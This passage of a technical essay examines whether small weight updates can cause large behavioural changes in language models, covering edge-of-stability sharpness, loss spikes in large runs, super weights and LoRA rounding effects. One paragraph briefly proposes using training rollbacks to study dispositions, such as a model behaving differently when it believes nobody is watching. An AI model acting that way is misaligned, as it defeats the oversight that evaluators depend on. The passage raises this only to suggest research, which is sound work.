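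### Adam, mini-batches and larger models

Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, changes the threshold. For Polyak momentum, a common form, with a momentum parameter of 0.9, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues derive a threshold of 3.8/η instead of 2/η. In their experiments, the sharpness rose to the corresponding level and stayed there.

Adam also scales each weight's step separately, so the relevant curvature is that of the loss after the same rescaling, called preconditioned sharpness. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, give the threshold for Adam with weight decay:

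(2/η − γ) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of the weight decay and β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the last factor is 19. At η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is about 38,000, and the weight decay makes almost no difference to it. Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. They found that the oscillations steer such optimizers towards regions of lower curvature, where they can take larger steps.

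Ordinary training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, which makes the sharpness harder to predict. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that under stochastic gradient descent the sharpness doesn't always settle, and that no simple formula gives its level. Larger learning rates and smaller batches both lead to lower sharpness. The researchers did find a looser version of the edge, in which a typical update sometimes raises the expected loss and sometimes lowers it, while a smaller step from the same weights would lower it consistently.

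For years nearly all of these measurements came from networks of about ten million weights, because calculating the sharpness of a large language model takes a lot of computation. Kalra and colleagues use a substitute that takes less. They take the update that training is about to make, try it at several learning rates, and find the smallest rate at which the loss goes up. Dividing 2 by that rate gives what they call critical sharpness. Measuring it usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

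They measured critical sharpness on public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights. It fell quickly at the start of training, then rose through the rest of pre-training on four trillion tokens and through a later stage on fifty billion more. This is the best evidence so far that progressive sharpening happens at a realistic scale, but it does not establish that the model was at the edge of stability. The learning rate fell to roughly a fifth of its peak during pre-training and then towards zero, which raised the threshold, so the model could have kept sharpening while staying below it. The evidence for the edge itself comes from much smaller models. In a GPT-style transformer trained with AdamW, learning-rate warmup pushed the preconditioned sharpness down. The sharpness then stayed at the threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose again as the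 rate decayed.

Critical sharpness also differs from sharpness in that, for plain gradient descent on a nearly quadratic loss, it is an average of the curvatures in all directions, each weighted by its share of the squared gradient. Suppose the curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in all others, and a tenth of the squared gradient lies in the sharp direction. The average is 2.9, so a single step lowers the loss for any η below about 0.69, though repeated steps diverge once η exceeds 0.1. This explains how the loss could keep falling for some 200 steps after the sharpness had crossed the threshold, and it means that a one-step test on the loss can miss an instability that has just begun.

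### What brings the sharpness to the threshold

Self-stabilization explains why the sharpness stays near 2/η, but not why it rises to that value. Cohen, Damian and colleagues say that this rise, called progressive sharpening, has no theoretical explanation yet. Two papers from 2026 address the question.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, regards earlier accounts as merely local and argues that gradient descent is forced to the threshold from any starting point. The argument begins with an exact formula for plain gradient descent on a smooth loss:

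change in loss = −½ × (step length)² × (2/η − c)

where c is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. Adding this up over a whole run, and writing E for the sum of the squared step lengths, gives

average c = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss)/E

with longer steps counting for more in the average. The loss can only fall so far, so if E keeps growing, the average must approach 2/η.

The result depends mainly on the condition on E. Suppose η = 0.1 and the loss falls by 2 in total. The average curvature is then 19.6 if E reaches 10, and 16 if E is 1. But a run that descends smoothly has an E of about η times the fall in loss, here 0.2, which gives an average of zero. The theorem therefore shows that a run can't keep taking substantial steps indefinitely without meeting the threshold, but not that a run which converges smoothly would have met it. It also doesn't explain why networks sharpen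 during training. Litman acknowledges that the result doesn't indicate how long training spends near the threshold, and that it excludes ReLU networks unless their kinks are smoothed.

In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 images. They compared ten optimizers that differ in their use of momentum, at learning rates from 0.0000001 upwards. After they corrected the learning rate for the overall amplification from momentum, the loss and sharpness curves of different optimizers almost coincided until each optimizer neared its own edge of stability. They conclude that the architecture and the task determine how a network sharpens, while the optimizer determines where the sharpening stops.

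Lee and Lee also dispute that sharpening always occurs. At the lowest learning rates, their networks ended with less sharpness than they started with. But those runs may have stopped too early to show sharpening, during the brief initial dip in sharpness that Cohen, Kaur and colleagues had also seen. Every run lasted 200,000 steps, which at a learning rate of 0.0000001 is only 0.02 units of training time (learning rate times number of steps). The VGG network needed 14.9 units to finish, and the loss in Lee and Lee's slowest runs had barely changed.

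There is also some disagreement about which quantity equals 2/η. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) found that in a small transformer, several eigenvalues were 5% to 14% above this threshold, while the curvature along the actual step was equal to it. This agrees with Litman's formula, which concerns curvature along the step. It also means that sharpness somewhat above 2/η is not a sign that training is about to fail.

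### From curvature to outputs

The descent lemma is about the loss, so its failure at the edge of stability does not by itself refute the claim that small steps make small changes. The instability is usually confined to a few directions out of millions. In the case that Damian and colleagues analyse, it restricts movement in only two, the sharpest direction and the one in which sharpness changes fastest, and training proceeds normally in the rest. But a single direction can still matter a great deal, as with the rank-one update to a large matrix.

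If a network with one output is trained on squared error (halved, as in the examples above) and already fits its data closely, its sharpness determines how much a move in the sharpest direction changes its outputs. Moving the weights a distance t in some direction changes the output on each training example by t times that output's slope in that direction, and the curvature in that direction is the average of the squared slopes. A sharpness of 200 therefore means that a move of 0.01 in the sharpest direction changes the outputs by about 0.14 (root mean square over the training set).

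Seen this way, the edge of stability helps the safety argument by limiting how sensitive the outputs can become, though the limit loosens as the learning rate η falls. Farid reasons that a step changes the network's computation by at most a constant times η. But if the sharpness rises to 2/η, the slope in the sharpest direction grows as η shrinks, and so does the constant. Cutting the learning rate a hundredfold makes the step a hundred times shorter for the same gradient, but the slope can become ten times steeper, so the effect on the outputs may shrink only tenfold.

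But the limit applies only to an average over training examples. With 50,000 examples and a sharpness of 200, a single example could have a slope of more than 3,000 if the others were flat enough. The limit doesn't apply to inputs outside the training set.

An update that is stable on one loss can be unstable on another. Kalra and colleagues computed updates to the pre-trained OLMo-2 model from a mixture of mostly mathematical data. Those updates began to raise the loss on the original web text at about a tenth of the learning rate needed to raise the loss on other tasks. A developer who monitored only the loss on the new mixture could take a step that lowered that loss but damaged what the model had learned before.

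## Loss spikes in large training runs

Developers rarely measure sharpness in large training runs, but they all monitor the training loss. The loss usually falls slowly, with a little noise. Occasionally it jumps within a few steps, which engineers call a loss spike. After a spike, the loss either returns to its earlier trend or never recovers.

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. At a loss of 0.9, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41%, and at 5.4, about 0.5%. Guessing at random among 250,000 tokens gives a loss of 12.4, so a higher loss means the model is confidently wrong.

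### How often spikes occur

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the training of six open language models with 0.9 to 375 billion weights. To count spikes in the same way for all of them, the team computed a score at every step:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × recent median deviation)

"Recent" means the last 1% of the run's length, and the median deviation is the median distance of the losses from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the divisor equal to the standard deviation if the noise follows a bell curve. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. Bell-shaped noise would exceed 5 only about once in 3.5 million steps, so chance alone cannot explain the team's counts.

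The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. Its standard response to a spike was to resume from the latest checkpoint. If that failed, it went back to an earlier one, which it calls a rollback. Either way, the run repeats some steps, and the final model's training history does not include spikes from the discarded steps.

| Model | Steps | Spikes in final history | Spikes on abandoned branches | Rollbacks |
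| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The 375B flagship had the most spikes per step, but larger models didn't always have more, since the 7B model had about five times as many as the 32B model. The learning rate may explain when spikes occur. The 0.9B model's rate fell throughout training, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run. The other models trained at a constant rate after a short warmup, and only 43% to 67% of their spikes came in the first 40%. The team suspects the constant rate is the cause, which would fit the 2/η threshold, since it rises as the learning rate falls. During the flagship's later training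 on longer documents, the rate fell to a tenth of its peak and then stayed there. That stage had only 12 spikes in 57,000 steps, and ten of them barely qualified as spikes.

Most spikes are brief. In the flagship's first phase, half of the spikes in the final history lasted four steps or fewer. One raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. But another, on a branch the team later abandoned, raised the loss from 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. The run then resumed from about 2,100 steps before the spike and passed the same stretch without trouble.

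The team also tested whether the gradient norm could predict spikes, and found that it did so only in the last ten steps before one. In the first phase, a rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9. Spikes began on fewer than one step in 700, so even a rise of two standard deviations would leave the chance at roughly one in 200 per step, and most alarms based on such a rise would be false. The team adds that the rise may already be part of the spike, in which case an alarm would also come late.

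### The same data with different weights

When Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, its researchers tested whether bad data caused the loss spikes. They restarted from a different checkpoint and replayed the batches around a spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spike did not recur. The batches alone could not have caused it, so the state of the weights and the optimizer had to matter too.

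In the first phase of the K2-Horizon flagship run, the loss jumped near step 199,555 from about 0.9 to about 18, which is far worse than random guessing. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again in nearly the same place. Of ten such resumes, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The run got past this point only after a rollback to step 196,000. Spikes then recurred over the next thousand steps. Near step 200,520, the run resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to an earlier checkpoint got it past.

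The checkpoint at step 199,500 had an ordinary loss, but training from it usually failed within about 40 steps. A safety examination based on the loss would not have revealed this problem.

This case also shows how little the weights need to move for the loss to spike. In one replay the loss was above 9 at step 199,540, and no replay had begun to spike before step 199,538, so at most three updates separate a normal loss from one ten times as high. The run used AdamW with β₂, the decay rate for the running average of squared gradients, set to 0.95 instead of the usual 0.999. With that setting, no weight can move by more than about 1.2 times the learning rate in a step, apart from a negligible amount of weight decay. At the flagship's learning rate of 0.00014, no weight can move by more than about 0.0005 in three steps. In the earlier example of a 4,096-wide matrix, aligned movements of that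 size were enough to match the matrix's spectral norm. Nobody has shown that this happened in the flagship, but the jump in loss is clear evidence against premise 2 at production scale.

Other comparisons also suggest that the data alone does not cause spikes. The 3.7B and 36B models in *K2-Horizon* saw the same batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate, but one had 226 spikes, counting abandoned branches, and the other had 33. Chen and colleagues used high learning rates to make smaller models prone to spikes, then skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored an earlier optimizer state, but the spikes soon returned.

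Data still helps trigger spikes. Chen and colleagues found that a few tokens produced most of the rise in average loss. At the peak of one spike in a model with 162 million weights, the worst prediction came after a passage ending in "Command", which should have continued with "ery". The model gave the unrelated fragment "ible" a logit of 782, and its loss on "ery" was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma, with the same target, cut the loss to 12.7. A modest spike in average loss can therefore come with a drastic change on particular inputs. For example, if 0.2% of tokens have a loss of 300 and the rest are unaffected, the average rises by only 0.6.

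### When Adam's memory is too long

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces many spikes to the optimizer. Adam divides each weight's step by √s, where s is a running average of the weight's squared slopes, so the effective step size, η/√s, grows when s shrinks.

They first used a single weight w with the loss w²/2. Its curvature is 1 everywhere, so progressive sharpening cannot occur, and plain gradient descent converges for any η below 2. Adam spiked at far lower learning rates. With a momentum setting of 0.9 and a memory setting of 0.99, one run went as follows:

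1. The loss falls, and the slope shrinks with it.
2. Old squared slopes fade from the average, so s falls by up to 1% per step and the effective step grows.
3. At step 782 the effective step passes 38, the stability threshold for this curvature and momentum. The weight starts to swing further at each step. The slope grows too, but it is still much smaller than √s, so s keeps falling.
4. By step 845 the slope is large enough to push s back up, which shrinks the effective step.
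5. Once the effective step is below the threshold, the loss falls again.

In the 63 steps between crossing the threshold and the turn, √s shrank by about another 27%, which left the effective step about 37% above the level at which training becomes unstable. The length of Adam's memory determines how long such an overshoot can last. To double s, a single new slope has to be about 32 times √s at the usual setting of 0.999, but only 4.6 times √s at 0.95. When Bai and colleagues lowered this setting to 0.5 and reduced the momentum, s followed the slope closely, and small oscillations at the edge of stability replaced the spike.

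They then trained a transformer with about 10 million weights on synthetic reasoning problems and saw seven spikes. Before each one, s in the embedding layer and parts of the attention layers shrank by a factor of almost exactly 0.999 per step, as it would if the new slopes contributed nothing. All seven spikes occurred when the curvature along the gradient, adjusted for Adam's scaling, stayed above 2/η for three steps in a row, and briefly crossing the threshold was not enough. The three-step test uses the step after the one it labels, so it is more a way of identifying spikes than of forecasting them.

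Their largest model, which had 187 million weights and trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, also spiked repeatedly at a memory setting of 0.999, and less often at 0.9 and 0.85. The formal proof covers only one weight, and the researchers examined only a representative spike in detail in the large model. The experiment with shorter memory is stronger evidence because it changes the suspected cause directly. But the K2 Team's flagship model spiked hundreds of times even at 0.95, so a long memory can't be the only cause.

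The second stage is a difficulty for the step-by-step safety argument. The weights may hardly move while s decays, and two checkpoints from this period could give nearly identical answers to every test. The next updates could still affect them very differently, because those updates depend partly on the optimizer's averages, which are separate from the weights.

### When rounding makes a harmless drift matter

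Chen and colleagues study a slower failure they call a time-bomb spike. The run looks healthy for most of its length, then its loss begins to rise and never recovers.

The failure begins in the last layer, which turns the model's final hidden activations into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%, and so do logits of 1,000 and 1,001.

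Plain gradient descent would not push the average logit up or down. The slopes for the different tokens always add up to zero, since raising one token's probability must lower the others'. Adam upsets this balance by dividing each slope by its own √s, which is small for rare tokens. Suppose three tokens have slopes of −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and √s values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The divided slopes are −1, 3 and 2, which add up to 4. If the imbalance persists, all the logits drift together.

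This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but most developers calculate mainly in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only about eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. A small change in a logit of that size therefore either disappears in rounding or becomes a jump of 8. If logits of 0 and 1 have drifted to −1,025 and −1,024, both round to −1,024, and the probabilities become 50% and 50%. With rounding, the output is not even a continuous function of the weights, which is the weakest form of smoothness.

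To test whether rounding causes the failure, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered the best use of computing power for that size. They varied only the precision of the last layer. FP32 is a 32-bit format. "BF16 mixed", the usual choice for large models, stores the weights in FP32 but calculates in BF16, while "BF16 true" also stores the last layer's weights in BF16. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, that developed a time-bomb spike:

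| Peak learning rate | FP32 | BF16 mixed | BF16 true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | – | – | 0 |
| 0.003 | – | 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | – | 0 | 5 |
| 0.03 | – | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but without causing a failure. This is good evidence that the drift causes failures through rounding. The same kind of failure, with logit growth accelerating beforehand, occurred in models with 404 million weights trained on 96 billion tokens. Two of those runs had almost the same loss for most of training, until the one with the higher learning rate began to deteriorate.

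They also tested three remedies that keep BF16 mixed precision. The first, z-loss, comes from the PaLM project and adds a small penalty that grows as the logits collectively move away from zero. The second subtracts the average row of the last layer's weight matrix from every row after each step. The third, their own proposal, trains that layer with plain gradient descent and strong momentum instead of Adam. All three prevented the failure in the 28-million-weight models at a learning rate of 0.1. Calculating the last layer in FP32 also works but is slower and takes more memory.

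Chen and colleagues conclude that these remedies all work by keeping the rounding error small. But anything that stops the drift will also reduce the rounding error, so we can't tell from the remedies alone which of the two matters. In one of their own tests, they corrected a separate rounding problem in the calculation of the loss and its gradients. With BF16 mixed, no run then failed within the 16 billion tokens, even though the logits and their rounding error kept growing, which complicates their account. With BF16 true, the correction only delayed the failure.

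The learning rates are also unusually high. The smallest K2-Horizon model used a peak rate of 0.0008, less than a hundredth of 0.1. The experiments on time-bomb spikes also left out weight decay, which delays the failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to spikes in larger models under normal conditions.

In a time-bomb run, the last layer moves a long way before the failure while the predictions barely change, which is the opposite of the flagship's sudden spike. A developer who tracked weight distance would see a large change even though the model behaved almost the same, and one who tracked only the loss would notice nothing until late in the run. A better quantity to track is the size of the average logit relative to the spread of the logits, because the relative rounding error grew with this ratio in all the plotted BF16 runs.

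### How current large runs cope

The most common safeguard is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient whose Euclidean norm exceeds a limit. The K2 Team set the limit at 1, and clipping took effect on 1.5% of the flagship's steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. Bai and colleagues used the same limit in their 187-million-weight model, and both models still had loss spikes. Adam divides by √s after clipping, so if s has decayed, a gradient well under the limit can still produce a harmful step.

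Changes to the architecture seem to help more. *Spike No More* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2023) assumes that sudden growth in the gradient norm causes spikes, and derives two conditions that limit this growth: each layer should make only a small correction to the signal, and the skip connection around it should be strong. Experiments in the paper supported these conditions. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a report on a large language model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, claims no loss spikes throughout pre-training. Its developers credit small initial weights and extra normalization around each layer. Their evidence is a plot of the loss, but the K2 Team's rule can count a rise of about 0.06 as a spike, which would be hard to see on such a plot, so the K2 and *Pangu Ultra* reports may differ less than they appear to.

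Normalization also affected sudden spikes in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They compared five pairs of runs that differed only in whether the normalization layers had adjustable scaling weights. All five runs without these weights spiked, while all five with them trained smoothly. Yet the K2-Horizon 7B model had 509 spikes despite using a new form of normalization meant to improve stability. Its developers report that this normalization helped substantially, so the count might have been higher without it.

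Other developers accept that spikes will happen and limit the damage. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a system for training Ling, a language model with about 300 billion weights. When the system detects a spike, it skips the update and returns the data to later batches. If the spike persists, it lowers the learning rate. Unlike the K2 Team's approach, skipping an update lets the run continue from its current weights instead of an older copy.

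There is less evidence on newer optimizers. Chen and colleagues got their lowest training loss for a model with 1.4 billion weights by combining their remedy for the last layer with Muon, which limits the spectral norm of each update to a weight matrix, but this was a single run. They also point to Marin, an open project whose latest training recipe uses an optimizer that keeps the size of the weights constant. The recipe still includes z-loss, and removing it made the results substantially worse in the project's tests.

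### What a spike does to behaviour

A rise in the average loss means the model predicts text worse. The rise alone is not enough to tell whether the model has lost an ability, or whether any change will outlast the spike. *Every FLOP Counts* distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and hardly affect performance, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to the level of random guessing. A checkpoint from the middle of a wide spike would therefore fail almost any test of ability, and a developer would be unlikely to assume that it was as safe as the previous checkpoint.

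Lasting changes are harder to detect, because the training loss can return to normal whether the model has become better, worse or no different on new inputs. Bai and colleagues trained small transformers on 1,800 examples of an artificial task and tested them on 200 others. After some spikes, both the training loss and the test loss resumed their decline. After another, the test loss, which had been stuck at a high level, fell rapidly. In a different run the training loss recovered but the test loss stopped improving, and in yet another neither recovered. The researchers could not predict which kind of spike would occur, and they did not estimate how common each kind is.

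At a larger scale, *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) compares two language models with 6.1 billion weights, each trained on a trillion tokens. One spiked many times in the first half of training. The other, which had a modified attention mechanism, spiked much less and finished 1.26 points higher on average across the benchmarks. It led by about 4 points in language understanding and code, but the two were comparable on general and professional knowledge. The modified attention may account for the whole difference, so the comparison doesn't show what effect the spikes had. The similar knowledge scores do suggest that a model can go through many spikes and still end up with much the same knowledge as one that had few.

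Behaviour can also change sharply without a spike. In *K2-Horizon*, the 3.7B model's scores fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at a checkpoint 20,000 steps into its later training. The training loss showed no spike. At the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the fall. The flagship model had similar brief falls on two other benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* gives no cause. The model may have temporarily lost the ability, or it may have begun to phrase its answers in a form the scoring software could not read. Either would be a large change in behaviour that a developer watching only the loss would have missed.

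None of these measurements covers dispositions, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or behaves differently when the context suggests nobody is watching. Researchers could use rollbacks to study dispositions, because the abandoned branch and its replay start from the same checkpoint and cover the same steps. They could give both branches the same further training, then compare their dispositions as well as their abilities. They would need to use the ordinary differences between repeated runs as a baseline, and the developer would have to keep the abandoned checkpoints, most of which the K2 Team deletes to save space.

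## Weights and directions with outsized effects

In some language models, changing one or two weights out of billions does damage similar to that of a loss spike, which involves changes throughout the network. Yu and colleagues identified these weights and named them super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models, setting the super weights to zero and leaving all other weights alone. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles and accuracy on four-choice school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 13 means about as much uncertainty about the next token as a random choice among 13 options.

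| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

Removing two of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights raised its perplexity 3,663-fold. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose even more, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell by only 13 points. The test only requires a model to rank four answers, which it may still be able to do when it can no longer write sensible text. A developer who relied on such tests would have badly underestimated the damage.

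### Why one weight can matter so much

A weight's influence depends on the activation it multiplies. If the activation is 1,000 instead of 1, the same change to the weight has 1,000 times the effect. Under a squared-error loss, the curvature in the direction of that weight is then a million times as large, so weights that multiply large activations can add a lot to sharpness.

Super weights usually sit in a layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the result of the layer's main calculation back into the signal passing through the network. They produce spikes, which are activations far larger than their neighbours. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine positions were among the sources of the largest spikes every time. The spikes therefore do not depend on particular inputs, and training has adapted later layers to their presence.

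A weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Subramanian and colleagues took five other models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and set the two largest down-projection weights in each to zero. Perplexity and accuracy barely changed. The largest weights in the Qwen model were 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so small size does not explain the result. They conclude that the super-weight effect is not universal. But they didn't search the five models for activation spikes, the method Yu and colleagues used to find super weights. The test shows that size alone does not identify super weights, but it does not establish whether the five models have any.

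Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* that changing a single weight in certain dimensions of a LLaMA2 model could destroy its command of language. They also fine-tuned LLaMA2 separately on six languages and identified the weights that changed least. Disturbing 1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights, all from this group, raised its perplexity on Chinese text to 71,138, whereas disturbing a random 1% left it at 6.8.

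A little training could repair the damage. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, perplexity on Chinese text had risen to 73,408, and training on 2,000 Chinese examples brought it down to 6.3. English also recovered, although the examples contained no English. When they froze the disturbed weights so that training could not restore them, Chinese took about 50,000 examples to recover, and perplexity on English text was still 1,276 even then.

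### Training only the largest weights

No ordinary training step sets a super weight to zero. The weights that Subramanian and colleagues studied in OLMo-1B had an average size of 0.206. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.0001, such a weight would need about 2,000 steps in the same direction to reach zero. The changes in the table above show what the networks depend on, but a training run would produce them only if it went badly wrong.

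The same researchers also ran a test closer to real training. They froze all of OLMo-1B except a chosen set of between 100 and 8,192 weights, and trained those on the science questions with an ordinary optimizer for about 420 steps. The training loss fell, but accuracy on new questions dropped from 60.65% to between 25% and 26%, no better than guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. OLMo-7B's accuracy fell from 73.3% to about 26%. Training each weight's immediate neighbours as well made no difference.

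The trained weights changed by only 8% of their size on average, and none by more than 31%. For comparison, the researchers trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices of OLMo-1B, and accuracy rose to 64.18%. Adam moves a weight by roughly the same amount whatever its size. The random weights are much smaller than the first set, so they probably changed by a larger fraction of their size, but this did no harm.

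The comparison rests on a single random run, and it is unclear which weights the other runs trained. Subramanian and colleagues write in their method description that they chose the largest weights, but in their limitations that they used the positions Yu and colleagues had found from activation spikes. They had only two such positions for OLMo-1B, so most of the weights in a set of 100 or 8,192 must have been others. The safest reading is that training only a particular group of large weights ruins the model.

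Freezing the rest of the network probably matters as much as the choice of which weights to train. In normal training, the other weights also move and can adjust to a change in a large weight. Subramanian and colleagues think training a few weights while freezing the rest breaks relationships the model had learned. The collapse built up over hundreds of steps, and they did not report how early it began, so it is not evidence of a sudden jump.

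### A change of 0.0031%

Small updates can also make a model better at something it could already partly do. Developers often produce them with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new matrix = W + BA

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W, the two thin matrices of a rank-8 update have 65,536 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in W. After training, engineers usually merge the product of the two thin matrices into W and store the result in the model's usual number format.

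Rounding weights to the 16-bit BF16 format can erase most of a small update. In this format, a weight near 0.02 can take only values about 0.00012 apart. An update of 0.00003 disappears in rounding, while one of 0.00007 may move the weight by a full 0.00012. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this effect on Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights. Before rounding, the median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring values. After rounding, only about 2.6% of the adapted weights had changed, and the update had lost two thirds of its norm.

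Sandha and colleagues at Abacus.AI responded by including the rounding in training. At every step they rounded W + BA as it would be rounded for release, and calculated the loss with the rounded weights. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not use its true gradient to update the weights. They therefore calculated the gradient as if there were no rounding. The training examples were records of an AI carrying out programming tasks. They rewarded the model for matching the actions in those records, such as commands and decisions to stop, and penalised changes to its reasoning.

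The released weights differ from NVIDIA's by 0.0031% in relative Euclidean norm, measured over only the adapted matrices. The rest of the model is identical. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the new version scored 69.1, compared with the 60.7 that NVIDIA reports for the original.

They also trained a control with ordinary LoRA and rounded it only at the end. The control used the same examples in the same order, the same learning rate and the same random seed. SWE-bench Verified, in the last column, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

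| Version | Change in stored weights | Share of update kept | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, NVIDIA's figures | none | – | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| Original, Abacus.AI's test | none | – | 63.3 | – |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.0031% | 34% | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| LoRA with rounding in training | 0.0031% | 34% | 69.1 | 72.3 |

The two updates are the same size by every measure in the table and lost the same share to rounding, but only one improved the model much. The stored weights moved by 0.0031% in both cases, so a developer could not have told from that figure alone which version's behaviour had changed.

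The gain is less certain than the headline figure suggests. When Sandha and colleagues tested the original model themselves, it scored 63.3, so a like-for-like comparison reduces the gain from 8.4 points to 5.8, or about five tasks out of 89. The company evaluated its own product and tested several checkpoints from the successful run, which may have favoured the one it released. Each method had only one full training run. The control also differed in a second respect, because it was trained without the lower-precision attention arithmetic that the released model uses in service. Still, the scores are averages over several attempts, and the size of the control's update does not easily explain why it failed to improve on 63.3.

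Rounding also creates thresholds that a developer could miss. When Sandha and colleagues first tried their method on a version of the model with some weights in a 4-bit format, training ran for 105 steps without changing any of those 4-bit weights, even though the unrounded update kept growing. A developer who tests the unrounded weights and releases the rounded ones has tested a different model, even if the two are extremely close in weight distance. For the control, the stored change pointed in a very different direction from the trained one, with a cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

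### One constant vector per layer

The Nemotron update improved the model's programming without making it worse at general tests, which suggests that the update helped the model make better use of abilities it already had. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines how much of fine-tuning works this way.

When LoRA has changed a matrix by ΔW, the change adds ΔW × z to the output, where z is the matrix's input. If μ is the average of z over many inputs, then

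ΔW × z = ΔW × μ + ΔW × (z − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and the second varies. Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA on 18 language models and 17 tasks, mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning, then replaced everything LoRA added with the constant term. On average, the models kept 85% of the improvement.

This suggested a much simpler method, called a shift adapter. It freezes all of the weights and learns one vector for each layer, which it adds to the layer's output at every position of every input. The shift adapter reached an average accuracy of 0.746 on the 17 tasks, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the original models. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, it learns about 40,000 numbers, while LoRA learns 9.2 million.

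A shift adapter changes activations, so its results are not direct evidence about how far weights move. Its forty thousand parameters could also change by a large amount. But the trained LoRA updates change weights, and most of their benefit could come from shifting activations in the same direction for every input. A fine-tuning run could therefore switch on a behaviour across all inputs, including those unlike its training examples.

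Gröger and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning activates abilities that pretrained models already have, and some of their tests support this. With the shift adapter, four models learned to sort lists by the number of words, which a simple linear formula could predict from their activations before training. They did not learn to sort by the number of vowels, which the formula could not predict. LoRA did somewhat better on vowels in the two models on which they tested it, so weight changes can add something that a constant vector cannot.

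Other results make the conclusion less clear. When the researchers removed the constant term from LoRA and kept only the varying one, the models retained 61% of the improvement, so on these tasks either part alone could produce much of it. The shift adapter also learned an arbitrary lookup table of words, which no model could have known beforehand, scoring 0.86. The researchers reply that the model could already use a table and that the vector supplied its contents. If so, a constant vector can add new information as well as activate what the model already has, and its success alone doesn't show that a model had a behaviour ready before fine-tuning.

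### Random noise around trained weights

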